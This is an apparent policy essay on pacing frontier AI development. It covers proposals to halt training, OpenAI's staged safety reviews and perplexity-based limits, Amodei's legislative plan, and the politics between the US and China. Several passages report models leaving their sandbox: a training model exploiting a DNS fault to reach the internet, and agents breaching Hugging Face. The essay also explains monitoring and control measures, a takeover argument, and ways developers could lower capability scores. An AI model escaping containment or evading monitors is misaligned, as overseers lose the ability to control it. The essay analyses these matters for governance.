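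Keeping the model private and sharing only its results also has a political drawback. The developer decides whose diseases to study and whose software to scan, and the public learns little about the system. That may well be acceptable for a model that could help someone build a weapon, but as a permanent arrangement for AGI, it would leave one company with an extraordinary amount of power.

### The case for a halt

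All these options assume that someone keeps building stronger models. In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and it wanted governments to impose one if the companies would not. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No major developer stopped, and Elon Musk, who had also signed, announced a new AI company that July.

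Eliezer Yudkowsky did not sign the letter because he thought it asked for far too little. He and Nate Soares made the full case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that modern AI is grown more than designed. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a system performs well, but nobody can tell from those numbers what aims the system will have. Training can produce good behaviour without giving the system the aim its developers intended, just as evolution gave people a taste for sugar that now leads them to drink things with no nourishment. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off. A superintelligence with even slightly wrong aims would therefore have reason to displace humanity, and it would succeed because it would be much more capable. Everyone would die, so nobody could correct the mistake in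 the next version.

If that is right, releasing weaker systems first does not help enough, and neither does being the most careful company in the race. Each government would also have a selfish reason to stop and to make sure that others do, because a country that secretly built a misaligned superintelligence would die with everyone else. This differs from nuclear arms control, where a country that secretly builds weapons gains an advantage over the countries that kept their word. Yudkowsky and Soares propose an international ban, with all large collections of AI chips monitored. They suggest a limit as low as eight of the best chips of 2024, and think governments should be ready to destroy a data centre that violates the ban.

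One can support a halt on weaker premises. In October 2025 Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and many thousands of others signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, and strong public support. A signatory needs to believe only that the chance of disaster is too high to accept at present, and that the companies have no right to accept it on everyone's behalf. The incidents of 2026 made this position easier to hold. By November of that year, some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic wanted their own companies to stop training new frontier models.

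The most common objection to a halt is that nobody could enforce it, which is somewhat overstated. Frontier training needs enormous numbers of specialised chips, which only a handful of companies make, and in June 2026 the American government shut down two hosted models in an evening. But that order applied to one company under its own government's law, and it stopped people from using the models without stopping anyone from training the next one. A similar order could not have withdrawn GLM-5.3 from the people who had downloaded it.

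GLM-5.3 also shows how hard the rule would be to write. Z.ai built it on the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and produced the new hacking skills by training it further on longer and more varied tasks. A ban on larger base models would not have covered that training. Banning every kind of further training would cover it, but also a great deal of harmless work, and inspectors would have to check what a data centre was doing as well as how big it was.

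Agreement between countries is harder still. The Observer column reports Chinese concern that the American calls for a slowdown were a coordinated attempt to stop China from catching up. Amodei's plan to restrict the supply of chips to China at the same time probably added to that concern. If only American companies stopped, the gaps that AISI and Epoch AI measured suggest that downloadable models would reach the same level of hacking ability in about half a year. Chinese developers could then surpass it.

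The selfish reason to stop also works only on leaders who believe the danger is real. A leader who puts the chance of disaster at 2% and values winning very highly may still cheat.

A halt would also delay or forgo benefits. Anthropic estimates the cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year, and Mythos-class models find flaws that people had missed for decades. Stronger models might cure diseases, in which case, as Nick Bostrom stresses, people would die waiting for them. Advocates of a halt can reply that people could keep using today's models, which still have years of unexploited value, and narrow systems such as AlphaFold would be permitted. The 2023 letter explicitly did not call for an end to AI development in general. Advocates can add that the benefits would still be available after a delay, whereas extinction is irreversible. How persuasive this is depends almost entirely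 on how likely one thinks extinction is. A ten-year delay is a small sacrifice to someone who puts the risk at 50%, but a large one to someone who puts it at one in a thousand and has a fatal illness.

A halt can also end badly, because unused chips might pile up and make the next jump sudden. A pause also needs some test for when it is over. Ball (2026) complains in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that even Amodei's milder plan never specifies who he would explain what he had learned to.

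### Karnofsky's deployment problem

A company that takes these dangers seriously may still want to deploy its models. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company, explained why in a series of essays in 2022. He compared AI development to a race through a minefield, in which one player's mistake can kill everyone. A careful developer with a powerful model faces what he called the deployment problem. If it uses the model too soon, it may cause a catastrophe itself ("action risk"), but if it waits, somebody less careful may cause one ("inaction risk").

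The developer might reduce the second risk by using the model to repair other people's software, help with alignment research, detect dangerous projects elsewhere or produce evidence that persuades governments to act. Project Glasswing focuses mainly on repairing software.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that careless rivals will cause a catastrophe, and that a cautious developer could halve that chance by deploying its own model for defence. If it waits, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 80%. If it deploys, with a risk *a* of causing a catastrophe itself, the chance is (1 − *a*) × 90%, so deploying is better if *a* is below about 11%. If defence removes only a tenth of the danger from rivals, perhaps because nobody installs the patches, the limit falls to about 2.4%. And if deployment increases the danger from rivals by making them hurry, it can't be justified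 on these grounds, however small *a* is.

Anthropic held back the first Claude until ChatGPT had come out. In NDTV's *Claude 1 Existed Before ChatGPT*, Amodei estimates that this delay probably gained the world a few months and probably lost Anthropic the lead in the consumer market.

That kind of experience makes halting alone look pointless to a developer. The Tech Trenches blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it promised to pause alone if necessary, and $380 billion when it dropped the promise. The writer accepts that this does not prove the money was the cause. He finds the company's reasoning sound, which he considers the worrying part. A halt that bound every developer, however, would push the danger from rivals towards zero and remove most of the defensive reason to deploy.

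Karnofsky's argument also supports only limited release. Defenders needed Mythos Preview in April 2026, and they got it without a public release. The argument can justify training the model, but only if the estimates behind it are honest. The developer makes those estimates itself and has commercial reasons to understate its own risk and overstate its rivals'.

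## Who should decide when a stronger model may be trained or released?

Under Holden Karnofsky's argument, the developer judges when deploying a powerful model is worth the risk. By late 2026, even OpenAI and Anthropic said that companies should not make such decisions entirely alone. Some proposals would leave the decision with the company but tighten its internal rules. Others would give the decision to the leading companies jointly, or to the state.

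Nearly all of them are forms of pacing, which keeps much of OpenAI's original strategy. Companies would still build a series of stronger models, learn from each one in use, and deploy them, partly for defence. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in September that the world will need powerful AI to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Pacing replaces the default of releasing first and correcting later with a requirement that developers show their safeguards are good enough before further training, internal use or release. OpenAI had already written in 2023 that developers would probably need to slow down at critical junctures, but it did not specify who would decide when a juncture was critical.

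### The company alone

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

In the research stage, staff train and test the model in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, with no live internet access for frontier training. OpenAI does not yet trust the model's alignment, so it relies mostly on containment and monitoring. In the internal stage, employees use the model for practical work. They can give it access to the wider internet, the company's code and its Slack messages, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, so OpenAI relies more on the model behaving well and on monitoring that can intervene while it works. In the external stage, people outside the company also get access. Each review considers whether the protections together are enough for what the model can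 do and what it can reach.

Making internal use a separate stage is a real improvement. Several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened before the model involved was released, so a review only before release would have come too late. The weak point is who does the reviewing. OpenAI writes that its decisions "may be reviewed" with an internal advisory group and overseen by the Foundation's safety committee, so a second opinion is possible but not guaranteed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, went further and argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI wants this documentation to become as rigorous as the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power, but calls that an aspiration.

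On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training exploited a faulty setting in DNS, the internet's address system, and got limited access to the live internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has also built a control that can cut off further output from research models within 35 seconds.

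OpenAI also replayed the Hugging Face attack with its new monitoring. The monitor raised the alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face's systems. This was an easier test than detecting a new attack, because the monitor's designers already knew about this one, but the monitor also caught the September breach, which was new.

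Anthropic says it planned the delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model, and that no incident prompted it. It wants to use the time to protect the model's weights better and improve alignment, while smaller research projects continue. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others. The transfers may matter more than the new start date, because they change what staff will work on during the delay.

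Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait between finishing training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research meant to make later models more capable. The wait gives human researchers time to study each model before it helps to build its successor. Dario Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running away. During the wait, Anthropic may still use the model for safety and security work once it has judged internal use safe.

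Nothing obliges Anthropic to repeat any of this. A month earlier, the company had told investors in its prospectus that Amodei's call for pacing "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", a line quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Lawyers may have insisted on the disclaimer, but it is accurate.

### OpenAI's proposal for a shared limit

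A company that slows down alone does not know whether its rivals are doing the same. OpenAI complained of this in *People must remain in control of the future* and argued that shared standards would stop cautious developers from losing ground. It wanted the standards to require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. It also wanted evolving limits on how far superintelligence exceeds people, even if alignment works perfectly, because people may be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding.

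That requires a common measure of capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Take a test text of *N* tokens, and let *p*ᵢ be the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next at position *i*. Then

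log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*, where *n* = *N*

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a model gives the four tokens in a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4. These multiply to 0.04, so the log-perplexity is −ln(0.04)/4, or about 0.80, and the perplexity is about 2.24. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.24 equally likely tokens. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a log-perplexity of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

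OpenAI has published its own scores, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* matches them with the abilities that appeared at each level. The middle column assumes natural logarithms, the usual convention.

| Log-perplexity on OpenAI's main test set | Perplexity | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
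| Below 0.8 | Below 2.23 | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking answers to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown, though Pachocki expects further major abilities |

Pachocki thinks this measure captures general ability because most surprising new skills come from pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of data. If researchers find a way to get a better model from the same chips, perplexity reflects the improvement, which a limit on computing power would miss. He thinks AI could help produce a surge of such advances as soon as 2027.

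Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree on a score and commit not to go below it until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Developers would then agree on the next limit. But Pachocki set no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. He also did not settle on the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

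### What perplexity misses

Pachocki concedes four weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* reproduces. One is that companies' scores are hard to compare, because companies test on different texts and train on different data. They also divide text into tokens differently. If model A scores 0.80 per token with tokens that average four bytes, and model B scores 0.90 with tokens that average five, A looks better because its score is lower. But per byte A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.18, so B is the better predictor.

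This problem looks solvable. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, announced that its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies use the same tokens, so the scores are directly comparable. Suleyman suggested scoring other companies' models per byte.

Perplexity also doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. For example, nobody can tell from a score of 0.70 whether a model can design a pathogen. Pachocki himself warns that nobody knows which abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. That is a good reason to stop somewhere above that range, but it doesn't help much in choosing where.

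The most serious weakness is that perplexity does not measure progress made after pretraining. Teaching a model to reason at length makes it far more capable but leaves its score unchanged. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's scores barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop at GPT-4's score, they could still have made most of the progress of those years.

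In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure this gap using open-weight models. Among models with equally good base perplexity, scores on a broad capability index rose 52% as fast as at the frontier of open-weight models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result will transfer, especially if companies that had reached the limit put all their effort into other methods. Even halving the speed could be worthwhile, because it would return a company that had doubled its speed, as METR thinks Anthropic has, to roughly its old pace.

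The last weakness is that nobody knows the lowest score a model can reach. It must be above 0, because some of any text is unpredictable. As models approach this floor, the same improvement in score will correspond to a larger leap in ability. If the floor were 0.60, for example, an improvement from 0.99 to 0.94 would remove about an eighth of the avoidable error, while one from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half of it. Developers would therefore need to set later limits closer together, but they wouldn't know how close without knowing the floor.

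Companies usually want to look capable, but a limit would give those close to it a reason to lower their scores. They could do this by submitting an earlier version of the model or leaving out training data that resembled the test.

### The White House accord and competition law

The leading companies have one joint agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

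Under the one-page accord, each company is to monitor its models during training and deployment, have both an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator check those controls, and put an independent board committee in charge of the whole arrangement. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method. It also places no limit on how fast the companies move. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead while the companies police themselves. The accord has had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when it let four outside groups assess its safety work.

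The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop joint standards, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. These meetings are the obvious place to negotiate a perplexity limit, and Sam Altman has presented Pachocki's proposal as a way to advance the accord's goals. Others want a body with a firmer mandate, and a statement published in September by the New York State Assembly (2026) called on frontier companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify.

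Competition law is an obstacle to any such framework. American antitrust law forbids rivals to agree to restrict output, and a promise by the largest AI companies to delay their next models could look like such an agreement. Courts generally treat agreements on safety standards more leniently than agreements on timing, but a standard that nobody may exceed until a monitoring tool exists is close to being both. A 2004 law limits the antitrust damages that standards bodies can face, but not those that participating companies can face. Amodei acknowledged in his first essay on pacing that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Companies could publish their scores without agreeing on anything, but a binding joint limit would probably need the government's permission, and the government may want a say in the limit.

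### Amodei's plan for legislation

Amodei has asked for increasingly strong laws. In June 2026 he proposed mandatory testing by qualified third parties for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the others worse. A government agency would be able to block or withdraw a dangerous model. He used the American aviation regulator as his example, because aircraft must pass inspection before they carry passengers (The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*).

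In September he added a three-step plan. Each company would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on standards and speed, and democratic governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. His November essay filled in what legislation should contain:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess risks when they start training a frontier model and when they begin using it internally, as well as before general release. They would also disclose serious incidents.
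- **Testing and auditing.** The government, or third parties it approves, would test models and audit companies. Officials could block a release, or training and use inside the company, if the risk to society was unacceptable.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Companies would have to give independent assessors access close to that of employees.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next generation. The responsible agency could extend the wait.
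- **Safety standards that rise with capability.** Officials could stop the training or deployment of a model whose safeguards did not match its abilities.

Federal law would be a minimum, and states could go further in most areas. Obeying the law would not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it had carelessly caused.

The newest idea is a wait of 60 to 90 days before each generation of AI helps to build the next, which would limit a company's rounds of self-improvement however fast its AI works. A 60-day wait would allow at most about six rounds a year, a 90-day wait about four, and Anthropic's 14-day wait 26. The rule would therefore restrain a runaway process much more than today's companies, but it would still slow them. Anthropic recently finished a new internal model about every five or six weeks, so an extra 14 days would lengthen each cycle by about a third, and an extra 60 days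 would more than double it. These are upper limits on the delay, because staff and older models would keep working during the wait.

However, the wait applies only when a model is much more capable than before, so a company could make several modest improvements without triggering it. OpenAI has long recommended small steps as the safer way to build AI, but here they would let a company avoid a safety rule. A regulator could close this loophole by adding up all the improvements since the last wait.

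Critics quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) say Amodei's plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban superintelligence. Mowshowitz supports Amodei's principles but wants to know what would force a company to act on bad audit results. Amodei's answer is that officials could block training, which is a substantial answer if they are willing to do it.

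### The international agency proposed in 2023

OpenAI's leaders had once asked for more than this. In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, to oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. This international authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether companies met safety standards, and restrict how they deployed and secured their models. Tracking computing power and energy use would help it find projects. Companies and open-source developers below the threshold would be exempt.

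They also suggested that the leading developers, backed by such an organisation, might agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year. A yearly limit lets capability rise on schedule even if safety research has stalled. Under Pachocki's later idea, a threshold would hold until safety research succeeded, which might take three months or ten years. Amodei's wait, also a later idea, gives researchers time to study each model, but it ends on a fixed day unless extended, whatever they have found by then. Of the three, the threshold ties progress to safety most closely, but it is also the hardest for a company to accept in advance because nobody knows how long it would last.

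The 2023 authors expected companies to voluntarily adopt some of the rules an international agency would be likely to set, and individual countries to follow. Some companies and states have started to do this, but the agency does not exist. OpenAI still wants international standards that cover both open and closed models (Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*). Pachocki has said that auditors, government agencies or international bodies should enforce safety commitments like OpenAI's and Anthropic's on everyone (The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). The AI Futures Project had published a plan in which countries coordinated before the United States passed serious rules of its own, but it now thinks domestic regulation may be the better place to start (*How to pace the US frontier*).

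### Where Washington and Beijing stand

The American government does not want to pace development by law. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's call to slow down in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". His tone had softened by early November, when Reuters reported that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. But on 19 November Bloomberg reported that he had told foreign leaders his government opposed any robust regulation.

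The new Congress may disagree with him. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate after the November elections. An AI law needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, which he considers achievable because many Republicans are also worried. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat voted in favour, about 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate would have to join them. Wiblin expects that to be very hard without weakening the bill. He thinks narrower measures, such as protecting model weights from theft, could win large majorities.

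China's reaction to Amodei's September essay was hostile. The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. The Chinese and American governments have nevertheless begun to talk, and have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails, but gave no details. China said in its account of the meeting that AI should always remain under human control. Neither government has announced a limit on how quickly companies may develop AI.

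### Can anyone outside verify a delay?

Nobody outside Anthropic had seen a schedule that put its next training run in November, so outsiders can't tell a six-week safety delay from a project that was running late anyway. The 14-day wait is harder to check. A large training run uses a lot of electricity, but no satellite or power meter can show which model wrote a piece of code. The exemption for safety work makes checking even harder, because much research on how models behave is useful for both safety and capability.

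Amodei replies that embedded evaluators make pacing commitments verifiable. They could do so if they had access to the logs that show which model did what. Anthropic has taken some steps towards this, but OpenAI's first outside assessors have much narrower tasks. In an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, Sydney Von Arx said that only two of the four groups seemed to have real permission to talk to employees.

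An agreement among companies needs more verification than one company's promise, because each company has to trust its rivals. Pachocki's measure gives them a number to compare, but Microsoft tested its own model, and a joint limit would need someone other than the model's developer to run the test. Anthropic had not published any scores by late November, possibly because securities law restricts what a company can disclose for a time after it sells shares to the public.

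The state has the best tools because it can demand records and punish lies, but it still needs people who understand those records. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend building up the government's own expertise and developing verification technology now, before anyone has to rely on an agreement between parties that distrust each other.

### Would the rules protect the companies that helped to write them?

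Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that regulating firms that can afford large legal teams lets those firms write the rules and shut others out (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)). Anthropic replies that its June framework exempts small firms. The framework would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

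That protects a start-up that builds products more than one that hopes to overtake Anthropic, because the second would have to pay the full cost of the rules just as it became a serious competitor. Still, a company that spends $1 billion a year on research can afford auditors.

The objection is stronger against an agreement among companies, because firms that jointly slow down also save money on training and would set the conditions under which newcomers could catch up. OpenAI says shared standards should accommodate different technical approaches and leave room for many companies to succeed, but it would have a large part in writing them. Its June policy proposal also invites suspicion. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI had specified preemption, under which federal law overrides state law, far more fully than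 the measurements, thresholds and assessors the system would need. Amodei opposes broad preemption, which makes his plan less convenient for his own company.

A limit on capability would also disadvantage the leaders in one way, because others could catch up while they waited at the limit. That is good for competition, but *Racing to the Precipice* suggests it could be bad for safety, because the leading companies would be almost level when the limit was raised.

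### What if the regulator is wrong, or abuses its power?

Le Pogam also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses how to align the officials who could switch it off. The American government has already shown how officials might use that power. When it shut down two of Anthropic's models in June, it complained that Amodei had argued instead of complying. An agency that can extend a waiting period can also do so to punish a company that has annoyed the president.

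Amodei wants officials to act under clear procedures, with testing by qualified bodies. That would be an improvement on what happened in June, when the government acted under a law written for other purposes. As a further safeguard, the 2023 proposal would have the agency concentrate on existential risk and let individual countries decide questions such as what an AI may say.

Mistakes are more likely than abuse. Fist and colleagues are not sure that pacing would do more good than harm, partly because governments might carry it out badly. They prefer rules that target only serious and irreversible dangers, don't put cautious companies at a disadvantage, and are hard to use to concentrate power. If pacing becomes necessary, they want companies to move resources from the riskiest research into safety or into spreading existing AI, which is close to what Anthropic is doing with its staff.

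Regulators can also be too lenient, and a company might then treat official approval as proof that its model is safe. Amodei's rule that compliance should not excuse carelessness partly addresses this. In Britain, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes a gentler approach, in which the institute helps develop good practice without imposing it, and formal standards may follow. This approach gives the institute very little power, so it avoids most abuses of power.

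None of this makes companies better judges. OpenAI underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face. A regulator's mistake can delay a useful product for months, and people may die if that product is a new medicine, but a developer's mistake can cause irreversible harm. This difference is a reason to give an outside body the power to block the few most capable models, but not a general power to supervise the industry.

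### What if rivals do not slow down?

This objection applies first to competitors in the same country. Freedom Bunker notes that Google has introduced four frontier models since mid-October, while Anthropic was preparing to slow down. A law would bind both companies, and it is the only remedy that does not depend on Google's agreement.

American law does not bind China. Amodei wants an extra year or two for safety work, but he estimates that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If American companies halved their speed while Chinese companies kept to the old pace, then after two years the Americans would have made one year's progress, gaining one extra year but losing 12 months of their lead. Under these assumptions, each extra month shortens the lead by a month, so a unilateral slowdown of the length Amodei wants would use up the whole lead, and probably more.

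He has two replies. The first is to enlarge the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips. He supports three bills in Congress that would do this, as does Zvi Mowshowitz. The second is to negotiate with China, even though compliance will be hard to verify. The first reply makes the second harder, since the export controls are part of the reason China distrusts the offer. A defender could answer that a country in a weaker position has more reason to negotiate.

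The calculation may also be too pessimistic. Chinese developers learn much from American models, so slower American progress would probably slow them too. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than it looks, because following the leaders is easier than going beyond them. If he is right, China might catch up and then advance no faster than the United States.

The 2023 proposal is the only one of these plans that would put foreign developers under the same authority as American ones, and it is the furthest from existing. A shorter delay could begin without it. By Amodei's estimate, American companies would still be ahead after a single 60-day delay. But if they delayed every generation by 60 days, then within a year or so they would need China to slow down too, or more effective chip controls, to stay ahead.
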